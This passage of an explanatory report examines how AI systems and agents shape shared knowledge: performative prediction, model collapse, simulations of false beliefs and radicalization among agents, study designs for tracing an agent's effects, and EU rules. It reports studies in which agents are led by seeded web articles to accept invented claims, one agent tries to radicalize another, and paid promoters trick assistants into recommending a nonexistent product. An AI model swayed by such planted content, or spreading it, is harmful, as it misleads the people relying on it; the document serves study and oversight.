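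Hobby groups may remain a fair comparison for longer, because a chatbot can't make the things members show each other, such as a knitted scarf. But the longer researchers wait for people to adopt the technology, the more other events can affect the comparison. When Ibrahim and Zaki extended their study to 2024–25, posts in the advice groups were 24 per cent higher, relative to the hobby groups, than in 2021–22. By then Google had signed a licensing deal with Reddit and begun putting AI summaries above its search results, both of which could have changed how many people reached those groups. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore don't attribute the rise to ChatGPT.

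## Models and simulations of feedback between AI systems and human knowledge

Once AI has reached every forum, researchers have no unaffected forum to use for comparison. They can still calculate what would follow from an assumption, for example that people who get good answers from a chatbot stop writing answers for others. Such a calculation can show how a small effect grows as it repeats and which quantities are worth tracking, but it can't measure the effect.

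### When a forecast changes the outcome

AI companies retrain their models on recent data, some of which their earlier models helped to produce. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out a mathematical framework for this problem. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For instance, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

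Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, D, which describes how often each combination of facts and outcomes occurs. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with settings θ. New data then come from D(θ), so they no longer describe a world without the model.

The simplest example is a biased coin, but the same reasoning applies to sales of eye drops. Suppose a website forecasts how likely each patient is to buy a well-known brand, and shows the patient the forecast. Of those who have bought the brand before, 60 per cent would buy it again if they saw no forecast. For each point the forecast is above 50 per cent, the share who buy rises by 0.3 points. The website trains its first model on old data, and the model forecasts 60 per cent. That is ten points above 50, so 63 per cent of these patients buy.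 The website then retrains the model on the new sales, and the new forecast is 63 per cent.

| | Forecast | Patients who buy |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | none | 60.0% |
| First model | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| Retrained once | 63.0% | 63.9% |
| Retrained twice | 63.9% | 64.2% |
| After many rounds | 64.3% | 64.3% |

Perdomo and colleagues call the model in the last row performatively stable. It is the best model for the data that result from its use, so retraining does not change it. The website's own records would show a perfect forecast, although 4.3 points of the sales happen only because of the forecast.

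The website could recover the missing 60 per cent by comparing two versions of its model. Raising the forecast by 3 points raised purchases by 0.9 points, or 0.3 per point. The first forecast was ten points above 50, so it added 3 points to purchases, and subtracting these from 63 per cent gives 60. This works only if the response is linear and nothing else changed between the versions, but it is a good reason to keep each version's results separate.

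A stable model doesn't always have the smallest errors. In this example, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is 75 per cent, even though only 67.5 per cent of patients would then buy. It does better because it moves the share who buy further from half, which makes patients' choices easier to predict. A company that cares only about accuracy can therefore have a reason to steer people. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in general neither stability nor the smallest error implies the other.

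Retraining may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if

ε < γ/β

Here ε, which is 0.3 in the example, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's settings. γ is how sharply the model's measure of error curves upwards around the best settings, and β is how fast the slope of that error can change as the settings or the data change. If ε is too large, retraining can cycle without settling. Suppose a clinic's website forecasts a busy morning and everyone stays away, so the next forecast is for a quiet morning and everyone comes. Retraining each day on the previous day's attendance would produce the wrong forecast every time.

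*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves more generally that a learning method converges to stability, however strongly the data respond to its predictions, if its average error ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. No single forecast is stable for the clinic, so a stable solution there would have to be a mixture of forecasts.

For shared knowledge, the weakest part of the theory is its assumption that a given model always produces the same data, whenever someone deploys it. Text from an earlier model can remain on the web after that model is replaced. If the charity replaced its agent with a corrected one tomorrow, the clinic's reprint would still contain the six-week figure.

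### How far a system can move people

The same approach can measure how much influence a company has. *Performative Power* (2022) introduced a measure called performative power, which is the largest average effect that a company could have on people's behavior by changing its system. The effect on each person is the distance between what they would do with the change and without it, and the average is over everyone.

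Nobody can test every change a company could make, but testing one gives a lower limit on its power to affect what people do. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, hiding Google's AI summaries raised clicks on ordinary results by 0.23 per search, so Google can change clicks by at least that much on those searches. Its true power may be greater, because Google could make bigger changes and because some people's increases in clicks partly cancel out other people's decreases in the average.

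Researchers have also estimated the performative power of online search directly. The updated version of *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a review of the field, discusses a 2024 experiment that used a browser extension to estimate this power from the effect of a result's position. If a page gets fewer clicks when it is moved down the list, the size of the drop is a minimum estimate of the search engine's power over where people go. Clicks are weak evidence of beliefs, so an equivalent study of chatbots would have to vary the answers and then ask people what they believed.

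*Performative Power* also shows how competition can limit this influence. In its market model, a monopoly can have a lot of power, but two companies with perfectly interchangeable services can have none, because users can switch if one company tries to influence them. This depends on users noticing the influence. A patient who hears "six weeks" from one chatbot has no reason to switch, and switching wouldn't help if both chatbots drew on the same page.

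### Losing rare cases

Language models write text that later models may learn from. Training on this text can cause model collapse, the gradual loss of rare cases. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in Nature in 2024.

Some of the loss happens by chance. Suppose a model mentions an unusual side effect on one page in 1,000, on average, and the next model trains only on 1,000 of those pages. The chance that none of them mentions the side effect is 37 per cent (0.999^1000). If none does, the new model can't pass the information on, so the loss is permanent. Real training sets are far larger, but many facts in them appear on only a handful of pages.

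Models can also lose rare cases systematically, because developers often set them to favour likely wording. Suppose 10 per cent of pages on eye drops (odds of 1 to 9) mention a preservative-free version that needs different storage. If a model squares those odds when it writes, it mentions this version on about 1.2 per cent of its pages. A second model trained on those pages, and squaring the odds again, would mention it on about 0.015 per cent.

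Adding new human-written pages to each training set would keep mentions of the preservative-free version from disappearing, but would leave them rarer than they should be. If half of each training set were new human-written pages, the share of training pages that mention this version would fall to 5.6 per cent in the first round and then settle at 5.1 per cent. If only a tenth were human-written, the share would settle at about 1 per cent.

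Keeping old data also limits how much error builds up. In a simple example, each model estimates one number, such as the average age of glaucoma patients, from a batch of data that the previous model generated. If each new batch replaces the last, random errors add up, and the variance of the estimate after ten rounds is ten times what it was after one. If each model instead trains on every batch so far, including the original human one, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the data. The variance then grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … and never exceeds 1.65 times its starting value.

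Model collapse therefore depends heavily on the assumption that AI text replaces human text instead of being added to it. Most of the web still seems to be written by people, and AI companies can keep the text they have already collected. That is reassuring, but new human-written pages may not preserve rare information, since a person who copies standard advice from a chatbot adds a page without restoring the rare cases it omits. A useful test would be to ask successive models from the same company about facts of known rarity and see whether the rarest disappear first. The models should be of similar size, since larger ones generally remember more.

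### A stock of knowledge that runs down

Mixing in human writing works only if people keep writing. "Knowledge collapse" often refers to the argument that people who rely on AI will stop producing the public knowledge that AI needs. In the opinion piece *AI models must complement, not cannibalise, knowledge creation*, Al-Ubaydli (2026) warns that both people and future AI systems will progress more slowly if the flow of new ideas and discoveries weakens.

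Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar built a formal economic model of this feedback in 2026. In their model, good decisions require both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People who make the effort to learn about their own circumstances also add a little to general knowledge. AI gives them good personal advice, so they make less effort and add less to general knowledge. If people cut back their effort readily enough, and the AI's advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears.

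A simpler model shows how such a threshold can arise. Let K be the share of useful questions that public sources answer correctly, and r the share of people who take an AI answer and contribute nothing. Each year:

change in K = b(1 − r)K(1 − K) − dK

The term dK is knowledge that goes out of date. The rest is what people add, which depends on having something to build on (K) and gaps to fill (1 − K). The number b measures how productive contributors are. Knowledge stops changing when

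K = 1 − d / (b(1 − r))

and if b(1 − r) is no larger than d, it falls all the way to zero. The table uses b = 0.5 and d = 0.1, both invented.

| People who rely on AI and contribute nothing | Questions that public sources answer correctly in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 33% |
| 80% or more | 0% |

Twenty points are lost when the first half of the population stops contributing, and the remaining 60 are lost when the next 30 per cent stops. Early measurements could therefore look reassuring even on a path to collapse.

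But the model assumes that people keep relying on AI however bad the public sources become. If reliance fell along with K, so that r was always 0.9 × K, knowledge would settle at 58 per cent instead of collapsing. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether users notice the decline. Someone who gets a wrong answer about code finds out when the program fails, but a glaucoma patient may never learn that an answer was wrong. In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model, people have little reason to stop using the AI, because its advice on their own circumstances stays good.

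The simple model also assumes that AI adds no knowledge itself, which would be too pessimistic wherever AI makes discoveries and publishes them. Stack Overflow's loss of questions fits the worry that people will contribute less, but the evidence from Reddit's advice communities does not. Neither case shows whether the remaining contributors can replace knowledge as fast as it goes out of date. Researchers could begin to measure that by sampling old answers each year and recording how many are now wrong and how many of those someone has fixed.

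"Knowledge collapse" can also mean that people draw on a narrower range of knowledge. Peterson modelled this in 2024 with an AI that gives easy access to common views and leaves out unusual ones. Learning from it can shift people's picture of the world towards the common views, unless they value unusual knowledge enough to look for it elsewhere.

University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) provides evidence for the narrowing itself. Researchers asked 27 language models about 155 topics, from marriage to the Falklands War, in 200 wordings each, and extracted about 70 million claims from the answers. Even the most varied model, GPT-5, gave at least 18.7 per cent less varied information than a Google search. The study examined only answers, so it doesn't show that anyone's knowledge has narrowed. Variety can also be bad, since five pages that give different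 storage times for the same eye drops are more varied than five that all give the right one. To test Peterson's argument, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and see whether those who switch from search to chatbots end up knowing about fewer minority views.

### False memories on a simulated web

A simulation can give each person or agent a separate memory and let them talk to each other, whereas equations treat them as averages. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to study an AI version of the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory.

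Each trial had six AI agents, one of which had instructions to promote a false claim, such as that the pop group IVE had added a member called Sohwa. The other five had no instructions to take a side. For ten rounds, every agent searched a small simulated web, exchanged messages and updated a private memory. The promoter also published an article each round, and so did any agent that had accepted the claim. The trials covered 540 claims and ten models.

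When asked about the claims directly, the models accepted between 0 and 9.1 per cent of them. After ten rounds, the five agents accepted between 33.7 and 96.0 per cent, depending on the model and on which agents could talk to each other. Averaged over three communication patterns, the acceptance rate was 35 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 50 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 94 per cent for Qwen3-32B. In the Qwen family, larger models mostly accepted more of the claims.

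This looks like a rumour spreading through a group, but Yu and colleagues, using Qwen3-8B, also removed the sources of information one at a time.

| What the agents could use | Share who accepted the claim |
|---|---|
| Conversation, memory and web search | 84.4% |
| Web search only | 85.0% |
| Conversation only | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 6.6% |

Web search alone produced the whole effect. The feedback loop hardly mattered, because acceptance was still 83.1 per cent when the persuaded agents published nothing. Most of the result comes from how agents treat search results, and the simulated web made it especially hard for them to reject the claim. No background page mentioned the invented names, so nothing on the web contradicted the claim at the start. The promoter's articles had to state the claim directly, and the agents searched for the exact sentence, so they were almost certain to find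 those articles.

That is a fair picture of what happens with something wholly invented. Yu and colleagues describe a real case from 2026 in which paid promoters filled the web with articles about a nonexistent smart wristband, and several AI assistants recommended it. Bixonimania, the made-up eye disease, also had no existing sources to contradict it. The error about eye drops differs because the manufacturer's leaflet contradicts it.

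The team's attempts at correction suggest that contradicting a false claim greatly reduces its acceptance. Acceptance barely changed when the promoter stopped, because the articles were still there. It fell to 57.1 per cent when the team added articles that refuted the claim, and to 27.8 per cent when every agent received a correction. Reminding agents to think independently reduced it only to 79.7 per cent. These results are consistent with NPR's audit, in which real chatbots debunked about three-quarters of foreign propaganda claims, many of which reporters had presumably already challenged. A direct test would give agents false claims from the real world with varying amounts of published contradiction and measure how acceptance changes.

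The promoter's skill may matter too. Claude Opus 5 accepted 47 per cent of the full set of claims when the promoter was also Claude Opus 5, but only 10 per cent of a sample of 100 claims when Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote the false articles.

### Radical agents and simulated people

Agents can also change each other's views by talking. Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, paired two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. One copy played one of 3,309 characters, each with the age, religion, politics and other traits of a real respondent to an American survey. The other tried to make the character's beliefs more extreme over 30 turns of conversation. Every five turns, the team asked the character how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would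 support violent protest or go to war.

The influencer either reinforced a belief the character already thought important, which the paper calls resonance, or promoted one it considered unimportant. Both approaches worked on every measure, but resonance worked better. To compare them, the team subtracted the result of a neutral conversation from each and then took the difference, similar to the calculation for the two patients' forums. The gap already existed at the start of the conversations, which is odd because subtracting the neutral conversations should remove any difference from before the influencer began. The gap then widened, which is stronger evidence for the advantage of resonance.

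Reinforcing one belief also strengthened related beliefs. Beliefs that the character called unimportant changed much less. Seckin and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent has connected beliefs and isn't just giving higher and higher numbers. But a language model could produce the same pattern by staying in character. Some of the questions are also strange. For example, a character might have to say whether it would go to war over the opinion that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. The results for war also changed with the wording of the question.

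The result depends on the assumption that a character's answers reveal something lasting about the agent. The conversation doesn't change the model, so deleting the conversation would also delete the new belief. An agent that stores its conversations might keep the belief. A better test would give such an agent a small budget of real money, wait until it had moved on to other tasks, and see whether it spent any on the cause.

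Seckin and colleagues state that AI agents are not models of humans and that their study concerns the weaknesses of agents. Readers could easily forget this because the study's 3,309 characters have ages and religions. One model plays all of these characters, so adding more gives a more precise average of how that model plays different parts, but cannot show how the people who answered the original survey would respond.

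*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) places several extremist agents in a simulated population and reports that attitudes drift. The paper describes AI agents as "only approximate proxies" for people. The results depend on instructions that tell the extremists to spread misinformation or encourage bank runs, and on which language model plays everyone else. The opinion scenarios measure drift against a single survey of the agents taken before they interacted. Agents may answer differently if asked twice, so repeating that survey several times without any extremists would show how much of the drift is noise.

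### How many voices it takes

AI agents may also conform to a majority without being told to. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports on research in Science Advances that found this behaviour, and on two later preprints which suggest that agents also conform to wrong answers. Whether agents would speed up the spread of ideas among people depends on how many others must hold an idea before someone adopts it.

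A small change in thresholds can greatly change how far advice spreads. Suppose a forum has 100 patients. One repeats the "six weeks" advice unprompted, another repeats it after seeing one person do so, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. Eventually all 100 repeat it. But if the patient who needed to see one person now needs to see two, only the first patient repeats the advice. If an AI agent that needs to see only one person then replaces a later patient, the advice spreads to everyone again. Changing a single threshold in a simulation can therefore determine whether agents appear to do no harm or a great deal.

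Experiments can measure how much each additional source influences people. *Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (Lee, Lazer and Riedl, 2025) used a nationwide marketing campaign to randomly expose people to either one or two friends whom the campaign had encouraged to share a mobile data coupon. Comparing the two groups shows how much a second friend adds to the effect of the first. An experiment on AI could vary how many agents repeat a claim to each participant, and whether participants know that the claim comes from agents. Readers could easily count ten agents running on the same model as ten separate sources, even though the agents may share a single source.

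### Whether chatbots moderate opinion

In March 2026 John Burn-Murdoch published a simulation in the Financial Times suggesting that chatbots may moderate public opinion. In response, *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) sets out the argument in more detail. Social media companies reward posts that hold people's attention, whether or not they are accurate. AI companies sell to lawyers, bankers and other professionals who need accurate answers, and a chatbot answers what people ask. Someone who turns to a chatbot instead of scrolling through a feed should therefore get better sources and less extreme material.

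This argument depends mostly on people using chatbots instead of their feeds. Kotran cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 42 per cent of American adults said they use chatbots to search for information. But many of them may have given up a search engine and kept the feed, in which case they see as much extreme material as before. The argument also depends on chatbots' answers changing people's views, and in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, even deliberate persuasion barely did so when it came up only occasionally.

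Experiments with real people offer some support. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, ordinary chatbots brought people's decisions closer together, although most of the researchers who predicted the result had expected the opposite. A simulation built on those researchers' expectations would have shown decisions moving further apart. But the study covered single decisions, and nobody in it gave up social media. In a direct test, researchers would pay some randomly chosen people to replace some of their social media time with a chatbot for several months, pay a second group only to use social media less, and compare both groups' views with those of people who changed nothing. The second group is necessary because using social media less might moderate people's views by itself.

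## Study designs that connect an agent's actions to later effects

To measure an agent's effects instead of simulating them, an organisation has to link its action log to later records of what web pages stated or what people believed. Marchal and colleagues recommend following users over time and tracking what happens to stores of knowledge after a new agent arrives, though they call measuring "collective epistemic health" an open problem. Linking the log to later records requires something they have in common. For the glaucoma charity, this could be a claim, such as the six-week figure, that appears in both the log and a clinic's website. It could also be a patient who agrees to take part, or a region where the agent launched on a known date.

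### Preparing for an unknown mistake

The cheapest step is to archive a baseline before launch, but at that point the charity doesn't know which fact its agent will get wrong. Suppose the guide makes 400 claims and a survey of patients has room for 20 questions. If the charity picks the questions at random, the survey has only a 1 in 20 chance of covering the claim that later goes wrong. But the charity can search saved web pages afterwards for any figure, so it should save them widely, including pages from clinics and pharmacies, along with the main chatbots' answers to a fixed list of questions. The survey can then focus on the few facts where a mistake would do the most harm.

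The survey should also ask where people learned their answer. A patient who says "six weeks, it was on the old leaflet" probably didn't get the figure from the agent. Lai and colleagues argue that a baseline for trust would likewise have to record both how common an attitude is and which sources it rests on, so that researchers can follow changes in each.

A baseline shows what has changed since the launch, but not why. So the charity should also track some topics the agent isn't allowed to edit, to serve as a comparison, as the arthritis forum does.

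### Following a claim from site to site

After the launch, the log lists every public edit, so the charity can track the agent's published claims across the web. Someone first turns each edit into search terms, here the name of the drops, "time after opening" and "six weeks". Every month, software searches for pages that mention the drops, records the storage time each one gives, and saves a dated copy. A person then reads the matches, since a page may mention six weeks only to correct it.

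These records show where a claim spreads and who corrects it. Suppose 12 outside pages adopt the six-week figure, the charity corrects its guide, and three months later 7 of the 12 still have the six-week figure. The charity would know that correcting its own guide was not enough, and it would know which sites to write to.

A shared mistake can be a coincidence, because another site may have taken "six weeks" from an old leaflet. Two mistakes that appear together are better evidence of copying. Suppose the guide also misspells the manufacturer's name, and that 2 per cent of unrelated pages have the wrong figure and 1 per cent have the misspelling. If the two mistakes are independent, only 1 unrelated page in 5,000 would have both. Among 300 pages about the drops, even one with both mistakes would probably be a copy, either of the guide or of something the guide copied. The dated versions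 help show which came first.

Claims are harder to follow when agents pass them to each other in private. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* recommends tracing agents' identities and actions across systems and recording what each agent had permission to do. Marchal and colleagues suggest using a standard log to record the questions agents ask each other, the answers, and the sources behind those answers. An investigator could then see whether five agents that make the same claim relied on five sources or one. Provenance marks could also help, unless someone retypes the text.

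Even a perfect trace doesn't show what the clinic would have published without the agent. The clinic might have copied a different wrong page. To measure the guide's influence on other published content, the charity could randomise claims instead of people. If the agent has drafted 200 accurate updates that aren't urgent, the charity could publish a random 100 now and the rest six months later. Just before publishing the rest, it would count how many outside pages had adopted the new information from each set. The count for the delayed set would show how many pages would have changed anyway. This design would not measure the guide's influence on what anyone believes.

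### Following people for a year

A holdout is a randomly chosen group that an organisation keeps without a feature for a long time to compare its later outcomes with everyone else's. If the charity had 20,000 registered patients, it could leave 2,000 of them with its old search page for a year. It would need to track which group each patient is in, even when patients change phones, and give both groups the same survey. The comparison would show how a year of access to the feature affects patients' beliefs and habits, which a single conversation in a laboratory cannot show.

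If everybody answered, the standard error would be √(1/2,000 + 1/18,000), or about 0.024 SD. For the charity to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the effect would have to be at least 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.066 SD. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80 per cent chance.) Splitting the patients equally would lower this minimum to 0.040 SD, but 8,000 more people would go without the agent.

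The charity could also survey users some months after they used the agent and link their answers to their logs. This would show whether a patient who was told "six weeks" still believes it, which a donated chat history can't show because it ends with the last message. The charity would need consent, contact details, and logs that still exist when the survey takes place.

An agent's answers vary partly by chance, so patients who typed much the same question may have received different figures, in effect assigned at random. Suppose 1,200 patients ask about storage, 400 agree to a follow-up and 200 reply. Half of those 200 had been told six weeks and half four weeks. If 65 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second now believe the answer is six weeks, the difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 27 to 53. The comparison is fair only among patients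 who used the same version of the agent and asked in similar words, and the log records both.

The main weakness is that 1,000 of the 1,200 patients are missing from the results. Those who reply may trust the charity more than the others do, and so be more likely to believe its agent. The survey can also change the beliefs it measures, because a patient who is asked how long the drops keep may go and read the leaflet. Once the charity discovers the mistake, it has to tell patients straight away instead of waiting for the next planned survey, though it can ask what they believe in the same message.

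### When everyone reads the same guide

Interference, also called spillover, occurs when treating one person changes outcomes for others. Let Y(own, others) be the share of patients who believe "six weeks", depending on whether they have the agent themselves and whether others have it. The charity wants to know

full effect = Y(agent, agent) − Y(none, none)

but its holdout measures

measured effect = Y(agent, agent) − Y(none, agent)

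The held-out patients don't have the agent, but they read the guide that it edited.

| Patients | Share who believe "six weeks" |
|---|---|
| No agent anywhere (unobservable) | 20% |
| Held out, but reading the altered guide | 26% |
| Given the agent, and reading the altered guide | 30% |

The holdout gives an effect of 4 points, but the full effect on patients with the agent is 10 points. If the agent had only edited the guide and answered no private questions, both groups would be at 26 per cent. The test would then find no effect, even though the agent had misled 6 per cent of all patients. A larger holdout would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

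Interference can also make an agent look better than it is. Suppose experienced patients stop answering questions on the forum because they now ask the agent. Held-out patients who still depend on the forum then get worse advice, which widens the gap between the groups in the agent's favour. Part of the agent's apparent benefit is therefore harm to the held-out patients.

A holdout still measures the effect of the agent's private answers on patients who already have access to the altered guide. For many commercial products, that may be most of the effect. But a holdout is a poor test of an agent that mainly writes and edits what everybody reads.

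### Forty regions in random order

To include effects that spread through shared sources, the charity could launch the agent one region at a time, in random order. It would need to keep two versions of its guide, one edited by the agent and one not, and show each visitor the version for their region. If the agent launched in ten more of the 40 regions each quarter, then halfway through the year the charity could compare 20 regions that had the agent with 20 still waiting.

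Suppose it surveys 500 patients in each region. That makes 20,000 answers, but they carry less information than 20,000 answers from unrelated people. Patients in one region share clinics, pharmacists and local news, so their answers resemble each other. The correlation within regions is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between regions. If it is 0.01, then

design effect = 1 + (people per region − 1) × correlation = 1 + 499 × 0.01 = 5.99

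The survey is only as informative as about 3,300 independent answers (20,000 / 5.99), or about 1,670 in each half. The standard error is √(1/1,670 + 1/1,670), or 0.035 SD, and 2.8 times that is about 0.10 SD.

| Survey | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 regions, 500 people each | 20,000 | 3,340 | 0.097 SD |
| 40 regions, 1,000 people each | 40,000 | 3,640 | 0.093 SD |
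| 80 regions, 250 people each | 20,000 | 5,730 | 0.074 SD |
| 160 regions, 125 people each | 20,000 | 8,930 | 0.059 SD |
| 40 regions, 500 people each, with earlier answers that explain half the variance | 20,000 | 6,680 | 0.069 SD |

Doubling the number of people in each region barely helps. A correlation of 0.01 means that regions' true averages already differ by about 0.1 SD for reasons unrelated to the agent, and surveying more people only measures those differences more precisely. Even with unlimited respondents, a study of 40 regions could not detect an effect much smaller than 0.09 SD. Dividing the same 20,000 people among more regions helps much more, because the existing differences are more likely to average out.

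Measurements taken before the launch help by showing how the regions, and the people in them, already differed. The last row assumes that these earlier answers explain half the variance both between regions and within them. If the answers helped as much as they did in the eight-week persuasion study by Velez and colleagues, the smallest detectable effect would fall to about 0.044 SD, still larger than the 0.034 SD effect that the covert campaign produced.

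When about 20 per cent of patients believe something, 0.10 SD is about 4 percentage points. The basic regional design could detect a rise from 20 to 24 per cent, but would have little chance of detecting a rise of half a point. Detecting that smaller rise would take about 2,400 regions with 500 patients in each. Researchers who report "no significant effect" should always give the smallest effect that their study could have detected.

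The regional design can underestimate the agent's effect when information crosses regional borders. For example, a pharmacy in a region with the agent may copy the sentence into a blog that patients read across the country. Keeping places with shared media in the same region would reduce this problem, but the charity would then have fewer regions and lose some of the precision shown in the table. The design can also miss slow effects, because the comparison ends once the last region gets the agent. Giving the agent to a few regions much later would leave more time to detect them.

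The charity could also measure the interference by keeping a holdout inside the regions that have the agent. In the invented figures above, patients in waiting regions would be at 20 per cent, held-out patients in launched regions at 26, and patients with the agent at 30. The 6-point difference between the first two groups would be the interference.

### What European law requires

The charity could run most of these studies itself, but it can't see what patients read in ChatGPT or on other companies' sites. In Europe, the law will soon require some of those companies to keep records and share data.

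The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems for certain listed uses. *Article 12*, on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers, broadly the companies that develop the systems or market them under their own name, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. A guide by another law firm, Taylor Wessing, lists a similar duty for deployers. But an organisation that deleted its logs after six months could not link them to a survey a year later.

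None of these duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

*Article 72*, in the European Commission's amended text, will also require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance after release, to check whether it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, which might cover agents that repeat each other's errors. The article doesn't mention effects on readers' beliefs or on other websites. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, and it could use them to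 encourage providers to track those effects too. The charity's agent would probably not count as high-risk anyway, since it isn't obviously a safety component and explaining how to store eye drops is unlikely to be a listed use.

Separate duties cover general-purpose models, which companies use to build chatbots and agents. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. That is a small team for evaluating the models, let alone studying their effects on what Europeans believe.

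The Digital Services Act comes closer to addressing downstream effects, because it requires the largest online services to assess "systemic risks", including risks to elections and users' health. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and Reddit as a very large online platform. Both have until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

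It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT this covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations involve no search. They think there is a case for including the chat function in the risk assessment as a "related system", but leave open whether the Commission will designate it separately. Whether the rules cover a patient's question about eye drops might therefore depend on whether ChatGPT searched the web to answer it.

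Vetted researchers can request data from designated services to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by reducing clicks to news sites. Unvetted researchers, including some at non-profits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface. For ChatGPT, that is unlikely to include private answers, but for Reddit it could include a public forum for patients. These rights cover existing data, so researchers could request the records of an experiment that OpenAI had run but could not make OpenAI create a holdout.

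Outside researchers in the United States have less protection. Belli (2026), a co-founder of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, writes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that social media companies once gave researchers access to internal data but could withdraw it at any time because no law required them to provide it. Studies of slow effects are especially vulnerable because losing access in the second year may ruin them.

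### Observatories and evaluators inside AI companies

An independent observatory could archive baselines, survey the public regularly and compare many agents at once. The European Parliament called for an AI observatory in a resolution it passed on 12 November 2026 by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, 2026). The proposed observatory would belong to the Parliament. It would help committees assess AI laws and analyse AI's impact, and it would be "budget-neutral", according to *MEPs propose an Observatory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

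The resolution doesn't by itself create the observatory, and without new money an observatory could do little original measurement. At an assumed €5 per answer, one round of the 40-region survey would cost €100,000 before analysis. A small body could still be useful by keeping dated copies of important public sources and publishing a standard set of survey questions for others to use. But an observatory that assesses laws for the Parliament that passed them would need firm guarantees that it could publish unwelcome findings.

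Some evaluators now work inside AI companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made agreements of set scope with four outside groups in November 2026 and can ask them to delay publication.

This access could let evaluators check whether a company had measured its product's effects on the public and reported the results honestly. To study those effects themselves, evaluators would also need money and permission to conduct surveys. OpenAI's assessors could do this only if their agreed scope included it.

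### Objections to monitoring

Linking someone's questions about a disease to what they later believed creates a sensitive record. Tracing content back to its author has similar risks, as Marchal and colleagues warn. But most of the designs don't need to identify anyone. Archives and claim tracing use published pages, and a regional survey needs only anonymous answers and the name of a region. For a linked survey, the charity could send an independent body a code for each patient and the figure the agent gave that patient. The survey firm would send the same codes with the patients' answers. The independent body would match the two sets, publish only group averages and then delete the codes. A small group or an unusual combination of answers might still reveal who somebody is.

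Consent is harder to get for regional launches, since nobody can ask every resident whether they want a charity's guide to change. But the charity could launch the agent everywhere at once without asking anyone, and few people would call that an experiment. Randomising the order of regions exposes nobody to an agent they would not otherwise have encountered, and the charity can stop early if something goes wrong. This argument works when the charity doesn't know whether the agent is better than the old search page. It doesn't justify launching an agent the charity expects to mislead people, or withholding one it knows would prevent serious harm. The charity should also publish its plan in advance, and someone outside the project should have the power to stop the launch.

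Measurement also costs money that a small organisation might prefer to spend on patients. The charity can limit the cost by first saving web pages and tracing a few important claims, then paying for a survey only if these steps reveal a problem. Large studies are harder to fund because much of the benefit goes to people outside the organisation that pays, which is a reason for several charities to share a survey or for public money to support one. Şimşek's *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI* makes a similar argument about fact-checking: generative AI makes convincing falsehoods cheaper to produce, while verification remains expensive and too little of it gets done. It is also better not to run a study too small to detect the effect that matters, because people may be falsely reassured when it finds nothing.

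Companies have commercial reasons to keep their logs secret, some of them legitimate, since logs can reveal customers' plans or ways to misuse the product. But the public can learn the result of a holdout without seeing the logs, as long as the company reports what it measured, how large the groups were, how they differed and how uncertain the estimate is. If companies registered their studies with an outside body before starting, they would find it harder to hide an unwelcome result, and they could still keep individual conversations private.

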